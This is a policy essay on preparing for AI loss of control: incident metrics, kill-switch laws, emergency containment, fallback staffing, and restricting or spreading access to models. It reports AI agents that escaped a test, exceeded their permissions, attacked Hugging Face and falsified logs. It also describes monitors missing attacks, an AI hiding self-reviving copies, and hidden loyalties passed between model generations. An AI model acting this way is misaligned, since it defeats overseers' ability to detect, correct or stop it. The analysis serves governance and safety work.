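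Regular figures would also help against an abrupt loss of control. OpenAI's investigators later found that during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent each other more unauthorised messages. Requiring a report for every such event would have overwhelmed the government with thousands of reports. A monthly figure for how often agents exceed their permissions would fit in one line, and a steep rise in May or June could have led outsiders to ask questions weeks before anyone at Hugging Face noticed an intruder. With that figure added, the regular report helps whether control is lost abruptly or gradually, while a channel for incidents alone helps in only one of those cases.

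Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because companies may disagree about which actions are unauthorised, and a company with poor monitoring would report the fewest incidents. The Frontier Model Forum could draft the definitions, since its members know what their logs contain. A public office should have final approval, because the members would also benefit from definitions that undercounted unauthorised actions.

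## Emergency response and the ability to run without AI

A warning helps only if somebody can act on it. Emergency response includes deciding that an AI system is out of control, stopping it and restoring normal services. It is the investment most clearly designed for an abrupt loss of control, because an emergency plan takes effect only in an emergency. A government that could switch off a dangerous system might still not dare to if its hospitals, banks and power companies could no longer work without AI. Most of the debate, however, is about whether anyone could technically switch the system off.

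### From the alarm to the all-clear

In 2025 RAND ran one of its AI crisis exercises four times, with current and former US officials and policy analysts as the players. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did, and that the agents are spreading through networks worldwide. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from moving on Taiwan if it was behind the attack, but wanted its help in locking down networks if the agents were acting alone, and they doubted a government could do both.

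In a real incident, the first warning would probably come from a developer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. OpenAI has tightened its monitoring since its agents attacked Hugging Face. In June, on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Now, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

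A monitor can also miss the attack altogether. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. It caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

Someone then has to declare an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale that ends at Level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute placed three incidents from last summer, including the Hugging Face attack, at Level 2, which means isolated incidents. Yet its description of Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage and falsified logs. The institute assessed the incidents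 before the full technical reports came out, but officials in a crisis would also have to rely on early information. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding whether to involve other governments. Stix and colleagues would separate minor deviations from real losses of control partly by whether economic damage reaches the threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national. They worry that without an agreed line, people will raise alarms over small failures and stop taking large ones seriously.

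Someone with the authority to do so must then give the order. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a system, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would ruin a business that barely met the revenue test, but it would be about a seventh of daily revenue for one earning $50 billion a year from its system.

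The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not have applied to that attack. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the agents ran partly on an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

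Containment depends on what has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates systems that actively resist control from accidents, such as many agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow. It matches each case to measures of increasing severity.

| Severity | A system that resists control | An accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
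| Class 1 | Shutting down networks and denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers*, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an intelligent opponent, he recommends deliberate steps that stay in force until investigators confirm the threat is gone.

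Even the milder steps may be hard to carry out. RAND's players thought the government's ability to shut down connected machines was poor, and they did not know which infrastructure to unplug first. An executive at a security company points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI also runs on phones and laptops, so responders would have to find it all before they could stop it. (Published model weights, discussed under access, make this harder.)

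Recovery can begin once the system is contained, but reconnecting too early could restart the crisis. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and revives them when governments relax their restrictions. One suggested remedy is to use a second AI to hunt the first, although it would probably need almost as much freedom. The surest remedy is to replace the affected networks and computers, which would take far longer than a few days. An emergency plan should therefore assume that a serious halt could last for weeks.

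### What was ready by late 2026

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for AI providers that cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and define four levels of severity. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes preparedness for catastrophes as underdeveloped. Catastrophic risk appears mainly in non-binding documents, while existing regulation mostly addresses harmful content and ordinary security problems.

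In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and said that users should keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They had already restricted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through companies and local governments early in the year, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. These organisations had used OpenClaw for a few months at most, so they could probably return to their old methods without much trouble, but doing so after ten years of use would be much harder.

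The American government had less of a plan. RAND's players said it hadn't worked out how to find and shut down compromised systems and lacked the means to do so. Congress has several bills before it, but an attempt to fast-track one of them, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed in the Senate in September.

AI companies have held their own exercises. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarises an Axios report, says the scenarios include agents escaping from a test and a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. OpenAI says it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that much of the planning is about the political aftermath, including how to educate Congress after a major incident. Neither article suggests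 that the companies rehearse with the hospitals or banks that would have to manage without their products.

### When a halt costs too much to order

Suppose that a halt is technically possible. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that governments should take a drastic measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would do. They also have to allow for false alarms. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *L* the damage that a halt would prevent, and *H* the damage that the halt itself would cause. Ordering the halt makes sense if

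*q* · *L* > *H*

so officials need to be at least *H* / *L* sure that the alarm is genuine. If an escaped system threatens $2 trillion of damage and a month-long halt costs $100 billion, they should act when they are 5 percent sure. If the country has come to depend on AI so heavily that the same halt costs $1.2 trillion, they should wait until they are 60 percent sure. The system is just as dangerous in both cases, but in the second it has much longer to spread. If *H* is larger than *L*, the halt is not worth ordering even when the alarm is certainly genuine.

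A hypothetical hospital network illustrates where *H* comes from. It takes 1,000 scans a day and employs 22 radiologists. When an AI system drafts the reports, each radiologist can read 50 scans a day, so the network can handle 1,100. Without the AI system, each can read 30, or 660 in total. The network also uses AI to write up consultations, order supplies and prepare insurance claims.

On the first day of an AI halt, doctors type their own notes and see fewer patients. Hospitals cannot send patients to their neighbours, as they could after an ordinary cyberattack, because the neighbours have lost their AI too. By the end of the first week, 2,380 scans are waiting and the hospital network has postponed most planned operations. In the second week, staff order supplies by copying last month's orders, which works until a bad flu outbreak uses up the masks.

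The insurers have also lost the AI that settles claims, so the network is losing $3 million a day, and its $60 million reserve runs out on day 20. It then needs a government loan to pay its nurses. By day 30 the backlog has reached 10,200 scans. When the AI system returns, the network can read only 100 more scans a day than it performs, so clearing the backlog takes another 102 days. Some patients will have received a cancer diagnosis too late, but only 300 scans a day are urgent, and the radiologists have been able to read those throughout.

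Five years later, the AI system reads routine scans alone, and the network employs 8 radiologists. Without AI, they can read 240 scans a day, which is too few to keep up even with the urgent ones, and after a month 1,800 urgent scans would be unread. A health minister asked to support a halt would have to weigh the harm to those patients against a danger that might not be real. The government would still have the legal power to order a halt, but each hospital that reduced its staff would have made that power harder to use. No hospital manager would have had a reason to consider that effect.

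Recent outages suggest how quickly disruption can reach the public. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that failures in November 2026 affected email, air travel and banking in the United States, and that the administration said they were not linked. A general halt would disrupt these services at once, and for much longer.

### Keeping people who can do the work

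*Fallback capacity* is the ability to keep essential services running without the AI systems they normally use. It requires trained staff, written procedures that work without AI, regular drills, and spare equipment. RAND's players asked for some of this, including manual backups for connected machines, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue agent could not compromise.

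Twelve radiologists could read 360 scans a day without AI, enough for the urgent ones with some allowance for illness, so the hospital network would not have to rehire everybody. If a radiologist costs $400,000 a year, adding four to the current eight would cost $1.6 million a year. The network saved $5.6 million a year by going from 22 radiologists to 8, so it would still keep more than 70 percent of the savings.

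Spare AI systems are cheaper but protect against less. A hospital with contracts for two different models can switch when the government suspends one of them, but in a general halt neither model would be available. Spare systems would still be useful in many smaller emergencies, especially for small organisations, which are likely to depend on the same few models, according to a security executive quoted by ITPro. Stix and colleagues also suggest reducing the burden by giving AI systems only the tools and permissions that a task requires. People then have less to take over when a system stops.

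If control is lost abruptly, fallback capacity lowers *H*, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter a system from attempting a takeover. This is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh the threat and believe it, but the argument about *H* doesn't depend on deterrence. Fallback capacity also helps during outages unrelated to misaligned AI, which makes the spending easier to defend. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and that national AI strategies should treat resilience as a core element.

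The benefit against a gradual loss of control is less certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing authority to AI permanently disempowers people only when they no longer have a realistic way to take it back. Fallback capacity preserves that option. A government that can run its tax office without a particular company's AI can refuse the company's terms, and voters who dislike how a ministry uses AI can demand that it stop.

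Fallback capacity does much less for workers' bargaining power. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers today. If four radiologists are on the payroll only in case the AI system fails, the hospital can let them strike for months. They have leverage only while AI is halted, and the government decides when that happens. A small reserve of staff also does nothing for everyone else's wages, which Kulveit and colleagues argue are a large part of why firms serve people at all. Fallback capacity would preserve more leverage if people regularly did part of the ordinary work, say a fifth of all scans, instead of waiting for an emergency. That costs more, but it also does more to maintain their skills.

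Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as an accident that calls for circuit breakers, but a slow loss of control includes no change sudden enough to trigger one. A failed drill could be the trigger instead. For example, if a hospital could not read its urgent scans for two days without AI, its regulator could forbid it from cutting more radiologists until it passed the drill. This rule would stop the loss of capacity while people could still reverse it.

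### How fast skills fade

A list of trained staff is weak evidence of how well they would work without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a relative drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. If AI caused most of it, experienced doctors lost a noticeable part of their skill within months.

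Evidence from aviation is more encouraging about some skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments mostly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. The sample was small, but the pattern suggests that drills should concentrate on judgement. A hospital drill that only checks whether staff can find the paper forms would not test judgement, which is the skill most likely to have faded.

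Drills can't help people who never learned to work without AI. If 7 percent of radiologists leave each year and their replacements have always worked with AI, fewer than half of those who once worked without it will remain after ten years. Trainees would need a period of unaided practice, which would make training slower and more expensive. They might also resent learning a method they expect never to use.

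### Who pays for the reserve

A hospital that keeps extra radiologists has higher costs than one that doesn't, and in most years it gets no benefit from them. Vredenburgh's example of banks that ran down their cash is a close parallel, since a bank that runs short can borrow from another only if the other isn't short too. Fallback capacity would probably disappear in the same way if it were voluntary.

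Regulators can remove the advantage of neglecting the ability to run without AI by making it a condition of a licence, as they do with bank reserves. Unannounced drills would be the best test, because a manager can write an emergency plan without keeping anyone who could carry it out. These rules would work best for hospitals, water companies and local government, which don't compete with foreign rivals. They would be harder to sustain in finance and hardest in the armed forces, where commanders would fear losing to an enemy that had automated everything. But soldiers and police are also the people whose ability to refuse orders matters most if control is lost gradually.

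Governments would have to start while experienced staff are still working, because rebuilding a profession after its last members have retired could take a decade or more. A drill this year would require little more than setting a date and apologizing to patients for the disruption.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A standing power to shut down AI could make a gradual loss of control worse, because whoever holds it can threaten every business and public body that relies on AI. The threat would be strongest during recovery, when officials decide who gets their AI services back first. A government could restore the police before the courts, or a friendly broadcaster before a critical one, and give technical reasons for the order. Frequent alarms might get people used to central control long before anyone misused it. In two of RAND's four exercises, participants raised security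 and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many products. Gruetzemacher would count a recovery that concentrated power as inadequate, even if it restored every service.

Fallback capacity affects whether an emergency shutdown power is worth having. The hypothetical power discussed earlier cut the risk of an abrupt loss by 6 percent and raised the risk of a gradual one by 3 percent, assuming officials would use it when needed. If dependence on AI leaves only a 25 percent chance that they would, the benefit falls to 1.5 percent while the harm stays the same, and the break-even probability rises from 33 to 67 percent. If fallback capacity raises the chance to 90 percent, the break-even probability drops to about 36 percent. A country that passes an emergency law without preparing for a halt therefore takes on most of the added risk of a gradual loss but gets little protection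 against an abrupt one.

Expiry dates are the most familiar limit on emergency powers, but they work only if renewal is difficult. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. For AI, a sensible version might let officials order a halt immediately but require a legislative vote to extend it beyond a week or two. The vote should also cover the sequence in which services return.

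Judicial review would let a company or a citizen challenge the order before a judge who does not answer to the government. The review would have to come after the halt begins, since a system that spreads within hours leaves no time for a hearing first. Judges would also need to see secret technical evidence. A court that relies on AI to search its files and draft its rulings could not review a halt while it was in force, so courts should be among the first services to hold drills without AI.

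## Restricting or spreading access to advanced AI

A government can halt a dangerous AI system more easily if only two or three organisations run anything comparable, but everyone else then depends on those organisations and the officials who supervise them. People who mainly fear a takeover will therefore want few developers under close supervision, while those who fear a slow loss of influence will want capable AI to be widely available.

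### What fewer developers would change

*Non-proliferation* policies limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Export controls on chips are one example. A government could also require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, forbid developers from publishing model weights, or merge the leading companies into a single project.

If the danger is an AI takeover, limiting the number of developers should reduce it. Inspectors can watch three laboratories more closely than thirty, and a developer without close rivals has less reason to skip tests. Suppose five Western developers and one Chinese developer each run a 10 percent risk of building a dangerously misaligned system. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer builds such a system is about 47 percent. If the Western companies merged into one careful project with a 5 percent risk,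 the chance would fall to about 15 percent. The merger might frighten China into rushing, but the Chinese developer's risk would have to rise from 10 to 44 percent to cancel the gain.

However, developers probably would not fail independently, because they use similar methods and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If a shared flaw would make all six fail together, the total risk is 10 percent rather than 47, and a merger would help much less.

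*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, gives further reasons for doubt. Rival companies also examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and a merger would end that. Regulation could slow the companies down without merging them. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the lead over China, but China might pool its own, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan, where the chips come from. A project that politicians had founded to beat China might also be hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

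The effect on security is also unclear. A single project has fewer systems to guard and more help from the state, but it is a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious.

If the danger is a gradual loss of control, the case against a single project is clearer. Competition pushes companies to sell good models early and cheaply, and a monopoly wouldn't face that pressure. It could keep its best systems for itself and the government while schools, firms and opposition parties used much weaker ones. Forethought concludes that merging projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain. The conclusion also depends on Forethought's estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 percent. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely could accept the rest of the argument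 and still prefer a single project.

Licensing is milder than a merger but has a similar weakness. An official who can grant a licence can also delay it or attach conditions, and so can put pressure on whoever needs one. If there are only a few licensed developers, that pressure falls on a few companies. Representative Bill Foster wants operating licences for advanced chips, which would extend the pressure to anyone who runs AI on those chips, including a newspaper or a city governed by the opposition.

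### A shared project with a divided key

Having several countries run a monopoly is one way to keep its benefits while limiting its owner. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches such a plan, modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Non-members that also stopped such training would get cheap, restricted access and a share of the equity.

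The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and so could decide ordinary matters alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or setting its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of those countries agreed.

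These checks are stronger than anything in a purely national project, but some may be weaker than they look. The plan lets companies buy up to 23 percent of the equity as non-voting shares. If they bought all of it, and votes counted only the remaining shares, the American share would rise from 52 to about 68 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so only the rule about founders would still restrain Washington on major decisions. Kill switches could stop the project, but they could not help Canada or Japan run it if the United States took over the data centres on its soil.

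The plan would also speed AI up at first, to gain a lead big enough to slow down later. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. The lead helps prevent a takeover only if the members use it to slow down. The plan also doesn't protect citizens from their own governments, since nine leaders who restrain each other could still agree that none of them needs to share much with the public.

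### Seizing power with AI

A small group inside a central project might use its AI to seize control of the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes several ways advanced AI could let a ruler do without people who might refuse orders.

Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that obey them. For example, during a crisis with a rival power, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which takes priority, some of the robots might carry out an illegal order from the head of state.

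A plotter could also work secretly. The chief executive of an AI company that has automated its research could tell its systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until armies were buying systems with that hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the best system to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign. Plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

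A single project makes all of this easier, because nobody outside it would know enough to find a hidden loyalty and the army would have only one supplier. If three rival developers each had an independent 40 percent chance of spotting a hidden loyalty in a system that the army wanted to buy, the chance that at least one would spot it would be about 78 percent. A single project's own auditors would have at most a 40 percent chance, and less if their auditing tools had the same loyalty.

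A coup of this kind is sudden, but somebody could still correct the AI. Everyone else would suffer a lasting loss of influence, so the added risk belongs mainly in *g*, the payoff under the gradual picture. Some of it belongs in *a*, the payoff under the abrupt picture, because a plotter might rely on AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. Forethought expects that such a coup might succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves. A central project therefore loses part of its advantage even for people who worry only about misaligned AI.

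Forethought recommends deciding separately who gets access to each AI capability. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, and it should not be widely available. People who secure critical systems should get hacking tools first, under supervision, and others should get them later. A company's employees and outside auditors should have access to its best AI systems for research, so that nobody can build a hidden loyalty into an AI that they are unable to detect. AI that is skilled at strategy and persuasion should usually be available to the public, or at least to all political parties, auditors and foreign governments.

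The worst arrangement is for one actor to have exclusive access to a dangerous capability. Giving four or five independent bodies access greatly reduces the risk of a coup and adds little to the risk that terrorists obtain the capability. Those bodies can also notice if the system misbehaves, so this kind of sharing may help whether control is lost abruptly or gradually. But the bodies have to stay independent, and sharing access among them achieves nothing if a president appoints the heads of all five. A determined leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work hard to create the opportunity.

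### Single points of failure

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to non-proliferation on different grounds. They doubt anyone can enforce it for long. Many organisations already publish their code, data and methods, and training gets cheaper every year, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls to keep the same capability scarce.

Restricting access would leave society fragile even if the restrictions were enforced successfully. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. A policy that relies on scarcity also fails badly if somebody leaks the weights or a rival state trains its own model, because few people will have prepared for the capability to become common. Only the staff of a few companies would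 have the deep access that safety research requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, a society's ability to take a shock and keep its essential functions. They would put defences where the harm would occur. For biological weapons, that means controlling dangerous materials and equipment, and for hacking, helping defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Wherever possible, they would leave safety decisions to the people who use AI.

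They also see a paradox in the centralising approach, because a developer trying to keep dangerous AI away from people may give the AI more information and independence. A developer that doesn't trust its users may train the model to judge their intentions. The model can do this better if it sees private information such as their search history, and better still if it can act on what it finds.

The argument about fragility is strong, but the argument that old defences will cope is less so, because defences that work with or without AI may still be far too weak once AI is common. Suppose laboratories and police stop 99 percent of attempts to make a biological weapon. If ten groups a year can try, about one succeeds every ten years. If AI raises the number to 500, about five succeed every year, and the defences would have to let through 50 times fewer attempts to restore the old level of safety.

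Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition and open releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control, although they think such a system is unlikely. They recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. A government can reverse a decision about competition or procurement, but it cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

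### A programme for keeping people needed

People who warn of the "intelligence curse" discussed earlier have another reason for wanting to spread AI. They believe that technology shapes who has power, and they want AI to develop more like iron than bronze, two of their examples. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

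Their programme begins with preventing catastrophes, because a disaster caused by AI would create enormous pressure to centralise AI. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new diseases, use AI to rewrite old and insecure software, and contain AI systems that might be misaligned. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

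Next they would direct AI towards tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. Such a tool might do most of an engineer's calculations but leave her to choose the goal, supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and handle exceptions. Small businesses could adapt models to their own trade and keep control of their data. Cheap open models would hold prices down, which matters because a company can replace an employee with a system that costs $20,000 a year, but few employees could afford one to compete with the company.

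The programme also includes reforms of political institutions, such as campaign finance laws and faster courts, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards.

If the programme worked, firms would need people for longer, and people would have more time to acquire savings, skills and a stake in AI businesses before their labour lost its value. The programme's supporters don't claim that human work can stay competitive forever. In 2025 they expected it to stay competitive for at least a few more years, partly because the trend at the time suggested that AI was almost seven years away from reliably completing month-long software tasks. That estimate assumed that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured a doubling time of about four months, which would shorten the wait from almost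 seven years to about four.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Releasing a model's weights spreads access most completely, because no company or government can cut off people who have downloaded them. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), users can also adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work in early 2025, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A union or a small country could therefore build on these models without anyone's permission, but employers could also use them to replace staff more cheaply.

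Publication is also the hardest kind of spreading to undo. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard on a model that others have downloaded. The risk also grows with the number of operators. If 10,000 organisations run a model that could escape human control, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent.

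How long can restrictions on closed models keep a capability scarce? The answer depends on how far open models lag behind.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
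| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Hacking, with GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The sources use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap was still closing in the autumn. Averages also hide differences between models. British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

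An American law that restricted only closed American models would therefore keep a new capability scarce for about half a year. The leading open models come from Chinese companies, which an American licensing office can't regulate. A hospital network that needs a year to repair its software would still be exposed for about six months.

The lag could shrink or grow. If followers need the same number of improvements to catch up but make them twice as fast, a six-month lag becomes three months. But if the leading companies automate their research with models they keep to themselves, they could extend their lead. Restrictions would then last much longer, and so would other people's dependence on those companies.

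A rule could set the lag. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. If chip supply grows fivefold a year and training methods improve threefold, as in the earlier examples, effective computing grows 15-fold a year, so a tenfold gap is about ten months. Rivals would stay close to the leader, and the newest model would remain private while testers examined it.

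### Greenblatt's doubts about diffusion

Ryan Greenblatt shares the worry about people losing power, but in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* he is sceptical about much of the proposed remedy. He argues that companies already have huge incentives to build tools that make people more productive with AI, so a charity that funds more of them changes little. Such tools could also speed up AI progress and adoption, so they might barely extend the period in which people are useful. He doesn't count the popular programming assistant Cursor as progress on this problem, although the programme's supporters had cited it as a tool that keeps people in charge.

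He also doubts that open models can keep up with those of the large companies. Forcing those companies to publish their weights, even for highly capable models, would be politically hard. It would also be dangerous, because of biological weapons, misalignment and the speed at which AI would advance.

One of the programme's supporters commented on his post that the industry's focus on autonomous agents is perhaps half cultural, and so could change. Another commenter expects full automation to capture more than 99 percent of AI's value, which would leave little room for tools that need a person. If the second commenter is right, subsidies for such tools would delay the loss of leverage only briefly. The tools might still be worth funding where people have to stay in charge for other reasons, as in courts, but a general subsidy for AI adoption would be a poor use of the money.

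### Mandatory interoperability

Greenblatt's alternative is to let outsiders change a model deeply without receiving its weights. Under *mandatory interoperability*, AI companies would have to provide interfaces that let other firms *fine-tune* their models, or train the finished models further to change their behavior.

Suppose a farmers' cooperative hires a specialist firm to provide a model that bargains with supermarkets on its members' behalf. Through a secured connection, the firm sends the developer example negotiations and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The developer's computers run the model on the examples, calculate how each parameter should change to improve the score, and apply the changes to a separate copy. The firm can also attach probes to look for signs that the copy favours someone else. The farmers then use the copy, which never leaves the secured data centre.

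In a stricter arrangement, developers would hand their weights to several outside custodians, who would run these interfaces. That would make it harder for a developer to tamper with its rivals' versions.

| Party | What it controls | How it could defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights | Offer an older model, shallow access or high prices |
| Custodian, in the stricter version | A secured copy of the weights | Lose the copy to a thief |
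| Fine-tuning firm | The training examples and the scoring rule | Add a bias of its own, or try to remove safeguards |
| User | The choice of firm | Choose badly, for lack of any way to compare firms |
| Regulator | The definition of misuse | Stretch the definition to cover its critics |

Other industries have precedents for this. Regulators have separated the ownership of telephone networks from the sale of services over them, and many web browsers run on the same engine, Chromium. Greenblatt thinks AI companies could earn about as much as they do now, so they might resist this less than they would resist publishing their weights.

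The arrangement keeps the customised copies inside the data centres, so a model that misbehaves can still be switched off. This avoids both the main danger of open weights and the conflict noted earlier between an access programme and a shutdown power.

One weakness is that fine-tuning might not remove a loyalty that the developer hid in the original model, so outside auditors would have to examine that model too. Adding custodians also raises the risk of theft. If each organisation that holds the weights has a 3 percent chance a year of having them stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft rises from 3 percent with one holder to about 14 percent with five.

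Filtering out misuse would also be difficult. A filter has to stop customers from getting advice on biological weapons, and whoever runs it can refuse other customers too. Greenblatt wants companies to sell access as a commodity, with clear rules about misuse and little other discretion over customers. At a minimum, he says, the process for banning users should be transparent. Farmers who lose access to their model during a negotiation would also need a quick appeal.

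A commenter on the post doubts that the right to fine-tune would make AI companies less powerful, because they would still earn the profits and have better models than the public. Another replies that competition between fine-tuning firms could lower prices, and that the public would get safe access to models too dangerous to publish. The reply doesn't address the companies' better models. If a company keeps its newest system to itself for six months, the farmers will be bargaining using an older model. Greenblatt therefore wants companies to release models more often, which would narrow the gap but leave less time for testing.

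### The facts that decide the signs

In terms of the payoff formula, the options look roughly like this.

| Option | Effect on abrupt risk (*a*) | Effect on gradual risk (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing a few developers | Positive while open models lag well behind | Negative |
| Single national project | Positive if it uses its lead to slow down | Strongly negative |
| International project | Positive on the same condition | Negative, but less so if members can block each other |
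| Publishing the best models' weights | Negative | Positive while people still have work and money to use them with |
| General subsidies for adoption | Near zero or negative | Negative if AI mostly replaces people, positive if it mostly helps them |
| Sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent overseers | Slightly positive | Positive |
| Mandatory interoperability | Near zero | Positive if access is deep and cheap |
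| Defences against pandemics and hacking | Positive | Near zero directly, but they weaken the case for centralising |

The same person may be right to reject both extreme options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project is worth +5 if control is lost abruptly and −6 if it is lost gradually, while publishing the best models' weights is worth −4 and +3. The single project is then worthwhile only if the probability of abrupt loss is above about 55 percent, and publication only if it is below about 43 percent, so someone at 50 percent should reject both. If mandatory interoperability is worth −0.5 and +2, that person should support it, as should anyone who puts the probability below 80 percent. Intermediate options will often appeal to people who are unsure which kind of loss to expect.

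The speed of progress is the first of three facts that could change these figures a lot. If AI improves slowly, people have time to turn access into savings, skills and organisations, and defenders have time to make repairs. If it improves very quickly, open models create danger before people have gained leverage from access. Very fast progress also makes a central project more tempting to anyone who wants to seize power, so it strengthens the case both for restricting access and for dividing control.

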